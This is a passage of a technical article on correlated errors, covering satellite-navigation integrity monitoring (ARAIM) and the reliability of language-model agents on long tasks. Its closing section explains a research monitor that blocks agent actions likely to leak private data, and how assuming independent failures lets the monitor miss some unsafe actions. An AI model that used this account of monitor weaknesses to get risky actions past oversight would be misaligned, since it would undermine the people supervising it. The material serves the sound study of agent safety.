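*Implementation of the Reference Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (She, Misovec and colleagues, 2023) compared software from six research groups. Its settings list 25 effective samples for an approach and, for horizontal navigation, 450 for an hour or one for a single moment.

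Simulation can estimate the number of effective samples instead of giving an upper bound. *Integrity Risk Under Temporal Correlation for Horizontal ARAIM* repeatedly simulates an hour of correlated position errors and fault tests, then divides the risk over the hour by the risk at one moment. Using the resulting number reduced worldwide availability by at most about 1%. *ARAIM Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI* instead compares an upper bound on the risk over time with the risk of one sample, and gets more than 1,700 effective samples. With that number, availability for approaches with vertical guidance fell by about 6%. Since 450 checkpoints are enough for an hour, using 1,700 would be needlessly cautious for that period.

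*Impact of Temporal Correlation of Errors on GPS Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (Song, Milner and Macabiau, 2024) extends the analysis to the older RAIM that commercial aircraft already use. It also proposes new tests, because the existing procedure does not adequately account for correlation.

### Why a long-lasting error can still give many chances

It might seem that an error that changes over six minutes can give an approach of two and a half minutes only one chance of failure. Mimouni and colleagues discuss a model that shows otherwise. In a first-order Gauss–Markov process, the correlation between two errors t seconds apart is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the time constant. Their formula for the highest error over a period T implies that the effective number is about

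1 + (K² − 1)·T/τ,

where K is the limit in standard deviations. With τ = 360 seconds, T = 150 seconds and K = 5.8, this is about 15.

The number is so high because extreme errors are short-lived. An error of half a standard deviation can easily last for minutes, but one of 5.8 standard deviations tends to fall back towards zero and spends only about τ/K², or 11 seconds, above the limit.

The choice of effective number makes surprisingly little difference to the protection level. For a risk of 10⁻⁷ per approach and an error in one dimension, the figures are:

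| Assumption about errors | Effective samples | Protection level in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Identical throughout the approach | 1 | 5.33 |
| Gauss–Markov, six-minute time constant | 15 | 5.80 |
| Independent every six seconds | 25 | 5.88 |
| Independent every second | 150 | 6.17 |

Far from the mean, the probability that a Gaussian error exceeds a threshold falls so steeply that moving the threshold only 10% farther out reduces it 25-fold. Even with 3,600 independent samples, the protection level would rise to only 6.66 standard deviations.

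Mimouni and colleagues therefore recommend assuming independence between checkpoints. They prove a result, known since the 1960s, that for zero-mean Gaussian errors with known variances, no correlation, positive or negative, can raise the risk above its value under independence. The standard's single sample per approach is correct only if the errors are perfectly correlated.

A more detailed model can be more pessimistic than the assumption of independence. The earlier method based on a Gauss–Markov process gives 5.80 for a pure Gauss–Markov process, but 9.86 if 5% of the variance is independent noise, because it has to inflate the whole process to cover the noise. Assuming independence gives 5.88 in both cases.

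The effective number of samples only multiplies the risk per sample, so the risk per sample must also be accurate. That risk changes when a satellite drops out of view. *Impact Analysis of Satellite Geometry Variation on ARAIM Integrity Risk* finds that the usual assumption of a fixed satellite layout is optimistic. With one satellite out of service, the area where ARAIM failed its requirement grew from 13% to 67% of the globe.

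### When a filter averages correlated errors

The basic version of ARAIM calculates each position from measurements at one moment. *Sequential ARAIM Evaluation Using Time-Domain Versus Frequency-Domain Error Correlation Bounding Methods* (2021) examines versions that combine measurements over time, typically with a Kalman filter. This can improve accuracy, but the filter's estimate of its own error depends on how the measurement errors are correlated.

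Averaging shows the problem in its simplest form. If n errors are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. Now let the correlation between neighbouring errors be ρ, between errors two steps apart ρ², and so on. Each error then contributes its own variance and its covariances with the errors before and after it. For a long average, this multiplies the variance by

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

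With ρ = 0.9, the factor is 1.9/0.1 = 19. If each reading has a standard deviation of one metre, a filter that averages 600 readings and treats their errors as independent gives the average a standard deviation of 4 centimetres, when the true value is about 18 centimetres.

At one reading a second, ρ = 0.9 corresponds to a time constant of only nine and a half seconds. If the time constant is much longer than the interval between readings, the factor is roughly twice the time constant divided by the interval. For a time constant of two minutes, the factor is 240, so ten minutes of readings would be worth about three independent ones.

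This resembles the loss of information from repeated frames in the simulated drives, but that loss affected an estimate made before the system went into use. Here the receiver uses the wrong variance during the flight, and every protection level it calculates from that variance is too small.

### Bounding an unknown correlation

A filter can allow for correlated errors if engineers know how long the correlation lasts, but the duration varies. In surveying, *Time Correlation in GNSS Positioning over Short Baselines* found that one type of GPS measurement stayed correlated for an average of 115 seconds, with the duration depending on the receiver's surroundings and the satellite's height above the horizon. *Effect of Temporal Physical Correlation on Accuracy Estimation in GPS Relative Positioning* found positive correlation over about 20 minutes in the errors its model left unexplained. *Tight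 Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure* (García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel, 2020) warns that a filter's error estimate can be misleading when the time constant, which describes how quickly correlation fades, is uncertain.

Assuming the longest plausible time constant is cautious for an average, but optimistic for a speed calculated from the difference between two positions, because an error that hardly changes between them mostly cancels out. If each position error has a standard deviation of one metre and the positions are ten seconds apart, the error in the distance travelled has a standard deviation of 13 centimetres when the time constant is 20 minutes, but 40 centimetres when it is two minutes.

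One solution is to find a model whose power spectrum is at least as high as the true one at every frequency. The spectrum shows how much of the variance comes from slow changes and how much from fast ones. For a Gauss–Markov error it is

2σ²τ/(1 + ω²τ²),

where ω is the frequency. The variance of any weighted sum of the errors is the integral of this spectrum multiplied by a non-negative function of the weights. A higher spectrum therefore gives a higher variance for averages, differences and every other linear estimate, as long as the statistics of the errors don't change over time.

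The spectrum is highest at low frequencies for the longest time constant, τ_max, and at high frequencies for the shortest, τ_min. A single Gauss–Markov model bounds the spectrum at all frequencies if its time constant is √(τ_min·τ_max) and its variance is σ²·√(τ_max/τ_min). If τ is known only to lie between two and 20 minutes, the model has a time constant of 6.3 minutes and 3.2 times the variance. It gives a standard deviation of 41 centimetres for the error in distance travelled over ten seconds, just above the worst true value of 40.

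This bound still requires a Gauss–Markov error and reliable limits on τ. If the error also contains independent noise, the model must include a separate term for it to avoid the inflation that Mimouni and colleagues describe. *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* develops two methods that instead start with correlations estimated from measurement error samples.

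### Why the two mistakes need not cancel

Counting too many samples does not reliably make up for reporting too small a variance. Overcounting multiplies the estimated risk by a limited factor, but understating the variance increases the number of standard deviations to the limit, and the estimated risk falls exponentially with that distance.

A receiver designed for 3,600 independent samples an hour might set its protection level at 6.66 reported standard deviations. If bad samples actually come in clusters of 20, 6.20 true standard deviations would be enough, but the spare margin disappears if the true standard deviation is more than 7% above the reported one. Even if the error were constant for the whole hour, the margin would cover a difference of only 25%. In a long average, a correlation of 0.22 between neighbouring readings is enough to make the true standard deviation 25% higher than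 the reported one.

With a correlation of 0.9, the true standard deviation of a long average is 4.4 times the reported one. The protection level is then only 1.5 true standard deviations away, so the error exceeds it 13% of the time instead of three times in 100 billion.

The same correlation can also affect the two calculations very differently. When ρ = 0.9, an hour of readings is equivalent to about 190 independent ones for calculating an average. For calculating the chance that at least one Gaussian error exceeds 6.66 standard deviations, it is equivalent to about 3,100, because an error that extreme has an 88% chance of being back below the limit a second later. Assuming independence therefore overstates the number of chances to fail only slightly, which does little to offset the understated variance. In a receiver that calculates every position afresh from correctly modelled measurements,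 the variance is not understated, so assuming independence only makes the estimated hourly risk too high.

The draft ARAIM tests that Blanch and colleagues describe in 2026 account for both effects. The tests simulate measurement noise with a time constant of four seconds. This is short enough to give many nearly independent chances of failure in an hour, since errors ten seconds apart have a correlation of only 0.08. It is also long enough to stop a receiver from averaging away the noise within the time allowed for a warning, which would make its fault detection look better than it would be in flight.

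Each trial lasts a full simulated hour, so the result includes the effect of correlation without requiring a choice of the effective number of independent samples. Demonstrating a risk of 10⁻⁷ directly would take more than 300 million trials. The tests therefore make satellite faults about 800 times as likely and raise the permitted failure rate by the same factor, to 8.3 × 10⁻⁵, so that about 380,000 trials are enough. A receiver that exactly meets the requirement should fail about 32 of them, and one with twice the permitted risk should fail about 63. The draft sets the threshold at 45 failures.

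## Language-model agents on tasks of many steps

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a task and lets it act, for example by running commands or editing files. The model reads the result of each action before choosing the next, so the agent is a closed loop, and each action is one step. Its errors can persist too. For example, a model that misreads its instructions at step 3 will probably still be acting on the misreading at step 30.

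Suppose each step is correct with probability 99% and one wrong step ruins the task. If errors are independent, the agent completes 100 steps with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37.

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, its chance of getting 1,000 steps right is about one in 23,000. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in a debate in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write their answers one token, or word fragment, at a time. LeCun argued that if every token has some chance of taking the answer off course, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with its length. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that this calculation assumes that steps fail independently at a constant rate and that the model never corrects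 an error.

Even if both assumptions hold, long tasks may still be feasible. With reliability p per step, the probability of success falls to 50% after ln 0.5/ln p steps. This is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so a tenfold cut in the error rate allows tasks about ten times longer at the same probability of success.

### A half-life in human time

The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

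Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then halves with every additional period of length T₅₀, the 50% horizon:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

A constant failure rate predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had measured horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. By eye, his curve fitted the agents about as well as METR's, which has one more parameter. It did not fit people, who completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of tasks at 12 hours, where a constant rate predicts 6%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data combine people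 of different ability.

Horizons have grown quickly since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update gives recent models such as GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a human working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On Ord's model, an increase in the horizon from 59 minutes to 40 hours means the failure rate per human minute has fallen from 1.2% to 0.03%.

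The exact lengths are uncertain. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its test set in January, the set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and many of the human times for long tasks are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

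### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change with time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. At κ = 0.6, the failure rate drops by 24% each time the elapsed time doubles. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant rate.

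The change matters most for high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would reach 99% reliability on tasks of 35 minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of about two minutes if κ = 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times longer.

Hamilton took the falling rate as a sign that agents do better as they go on, although he warned that task length and difficulty are hard to separate in these data. Mixed difficulty alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose the agent never errs on half the tasks and is 98% reliable per step on the other half. Its average reliability per step is still 99%, but it completes 100 steps with probability

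½ × 1 + ½ × 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.57.

This is the convexity argument from the braking loop again, and assuming independence is pessimistic. The failure rate also appears to fall:

| Steps completed | Success, independent errors | Success, mixed tasks | Failure rate at the next step, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.53% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.23% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.03% |

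The agent fails most of the difficult tasks early, so the runs that remain are mostly on easy ones, and the agent has not improved at anything.

The same happens with any mixture. Let each task have its own constant failure rate λ. Among the runs still going at time t, the average rate is

h(t) = E[λe^(−λt)] / E[e^(−λt)].

Differentiating gives h′(t) = −Var(λ), where the variance is over the surviving runs. The average rate therefore falls as long as those runs differ in difficulty. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

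Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a Weibull curve with κ below 1 is always compatible with a constant failure rate within each task. In one simulation with constant rates and mixed difficulty, the fitted κ was 0.53, close to the values for real agents. The curve is also compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task, if difficulty varies enough between tasks. No amount of data on single runs can therefore show whether the failure rate within a task falls, stays constant or rises.

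Repeated runs of the same task can help. Suppose a task of difficulty Z and length t has success probability exp(−Z·(t/s)^k), where k describes how the rate changes within that task. Two independent runs of it both succeed with probability

exp(−2Z·(t/s)^k),

which is the chance of one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the rate is constant (k = 1), completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a two-hour task once. If the rate rises within a task, the two successes are more likely than the single long one.

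Zhao applied this to tens of thousands of METR's runs and found no model for which the rate clearly falls. It appears to rise for the five strongest models in the older of two datasets. In the newer dataset, the result disappears for tasks on which METR had timed people. Runs that share a fault, such as a broken server, would also make the rate seem to rise. Zhao reduced this problem by comparing runs from different batches, but could not rule it out.

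A rising rate in these data does not necessarily mean that the agent gets worse as it works, because a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as difficult for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30, then increases steadily, so human minutes cannot be treated as equal steps. To separate any decline in the agent from the difficulty of the task, researchers have to keep the steps equally hard and score each one.

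### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning. They gave the model a dictionary that maps common words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so a mistake carried forward did not count twice.

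Nearly all the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on.

To test how earlier errors affect later accuracy, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history of earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Some smaller models also did worse at turn 100 than at the start when the whole history was correct, so length alone can lower accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns, but inserted errors still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text the way it began.

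Whether self-conditioning makes the independence assumption optimistic depends on how many errors the task can tolerate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent errs in 0.2% of steps until its first error and in 5% of steps after it. Over 100 steps, its average error rate is 0.65%. An engineer who knows only this average and assumes independence gets these failure probabilities:

| The task fails at | Independent errors | Errors that lead to more errors |
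|---|---|---|
| The first error | 48% | 18% |
| The fifth error | 0.05% | 5% |

As with the two braking cars, assuming independent errors overestimates the failure rate if one error is fatal, because self-conditioning raises the error rate only in runs that have already failed. If the task can tolerate four errors, the assumption underestimates the failure rate by a factor of about a hundred.

Length alone does a different kind of harm, because the first error becomes more likely as the task goes on. If the error rate rises steadily from zero to 2% over 100 steps, a test of the first ten steps shows a rate of about 0.1%. Applying that rate to all 100 steps gives a 90% chance of completing them without error, when the true chance is 36%. The mistake comes from assuming a constant rate, and it would arise even if errors were independent.

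Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored several parts of each step separately. Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write a running count, add two numbers and flag the record if it had appeared before. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.2% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because the longest gaps between duplicates came late. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and errors in copying and adding changed little. One agent can therefore have several failure rates on the same task, and these can change differently as the task proceeds.

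When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The first error came after about 140 steps on average, a rate of 0.7% per step, but 63% of all lines contained a wrong count because the model kept adding one to a wrong number. As with the two-state detector, the chance of starting to fail differs greatly from the share of time spent failing. If each line independently had a 63% chance of being wrong, the probability of even five correct lines in a row would be below 1%.

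### Noticing and undoing mistakes

An agent that corrects its mistakes can complete far longer tasks than one would predict from its raw error rate. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and undoes 90% of those errors before they do harm, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

Serval measured recovery directly by adding ten to the model's count at one point in each run. Without help, the count was still ten too high about 20 steps later in all 20 runs. When Serval put the correct count in front of every new record, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20. The correct count came from a program that had the right answer, which an agent on a real task usually lacks. An agent that writes software can get a similar check by running tests, because the results do not depend on the model's assessment of its own work.

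Models that reason before they answer are also less affected by their past mistakes. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one, possibly because they did not refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned. Prompting the other models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. In a separate test, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If one wrong addition spoils the total, that implies a reliability of about 99.99% per addition, so by 2025 an error rate of 1% per step was already far too high an estimate for simple steps.

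### Retries and second opinions

Another remedy is to try again. If an agent succeeds in half its attempts and attempts are independent, at least one of five succeeds with probability

1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97.

If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its probability of success is still 0.5 after five attempts. METR's agents are somewhere between this case and independence. Zhao reports that an agent's repeated runs on the same task all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Retries therefore help less than the formula predicts, as do repeated camera images of the same stretch of taxiway. Retrying also requires a reliable way to tell which attempt succeeded.

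Repeated checks have the same weakness, because a second check finds nothing new if both checkers share the same false belief.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VStress*, tested this with five votes on whether an answer is correct. They generated the errors artificially, so that each vote was wrong about 35% of the time whatever the dependence between votes. They then compared the majority's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, with that of a single vote (66.1%):

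| Dependence between the votes | Strength setting | Majority accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 77.1% | +11.02 |
| Errors clustered by item | 0.25 | 74.3% | +8.16 |
| Common cause in the prompt | 0.50 | 71.2% | +5.07 |
| Drift over time | 0.75 | 68.4% | +2.30 |
| Errors aligned by an adversary | 0.90 | 64.9% | −1.25 |

The dependence changes in kind and grows stronger from row to row, so the table cannot show which kind is worst. The first four accuracies also match, to four decimal places, those the paper gives elsewhere for a single kind of dependence at the same strengths. The table is therefore better evidence about the strength of dependence between votes than about its kind.

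Voting can be less accurate than a single vote because three wrong votes out of five make a wrong majority. If each vote is wrong 35% of the time and errors always come in exactly threes, every wrong vote is needed for a wrong majority, and the majority is wrong in 5 × 0.35/3 = 58% of cases. This is the upper bound np/k from the braking loop, with five votes in place of n frames and three errors in place of k. If all five votes are always the same, the majority is wrong 35% of the time, the same as a single vote.

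Hu and colleagues also tested real AI checkers. One call had a balanced accuracy of 71.9%. Five calls to the same checker reached only 72.2%, while calls to five checkers with less correlated errors reached 80.2%. Agreement between calls to the same checker was also misleading. When a verdict required at least four of the five votes to agree, five calls to the same checker produced a verdict on 90% of items, and 75% of those verdicts were right. The five different checkers produced a verdict on only 59% of items, but 92% of those were right.

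### A monitor for outgoing files

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, consider a monitor that blocks an agent's action if the risk of leaking private data is too high. The monitor has rough failure rates for each tool, but usually no information about how the failures are related. If a tool that removes private data fails with probability p, running it twice on the same file leaves the risk at p, because the second run misses the same data as the first. Assuming the failures are independent would give an estimate of p².

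In their main example, an agent removes private data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to another company. File A contains private data with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272.

In the worst case, the tool fails only when file A contains private data, and never when file B does. The probability is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30. A monitor that blocks actions at a risk of 30% would stop the agent from sending the file if the monitor used this worst-case estimate, but not if it used the estimate based on independence.

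Solko-Breslin and colleagues compared the two calculations on sequences of shell commands from a public benchmark. They treated an action as unsafe if its worst-case risk exceeded a threshold of 20%, 50% or 80%. When the correlations were unknown, a monitor that assumed independence blocked 96%, 83% and 94% of the unsafe actions at those thresholds, so it sometimes underestimated the worst case. When they specified that private data in different input files were positively correlated and that tool failures were independent, the same monitor blocked every unsafe action but also many safe ones. At the 20% threshold, only 61% of blocked actions were unsafe.

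As in the braking loop, positive dependence can raise or lower the risk, depending on how the events combine. A leak from file A requires both private data and a tool failure, so positive dependence between them makes a leak more likely. But a combined file is unsafe if any of its sources contains private data, so positive dependence between sources makes an unsafe file less likely.

These percentages measure agreement with a calculated worst case, not with actual leaks, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues chose the failure probabilities at random. Their own method approximates the worst case quickly enough to use while the agent is running, and it blocked every unsafe action in these tests with few false alarms. But if an agent combines many files over a long run and nothing is known about how the risks are correlated, the worst-case risk can approach 100% even when each individual risk is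 small, and the method would then block almost everything.
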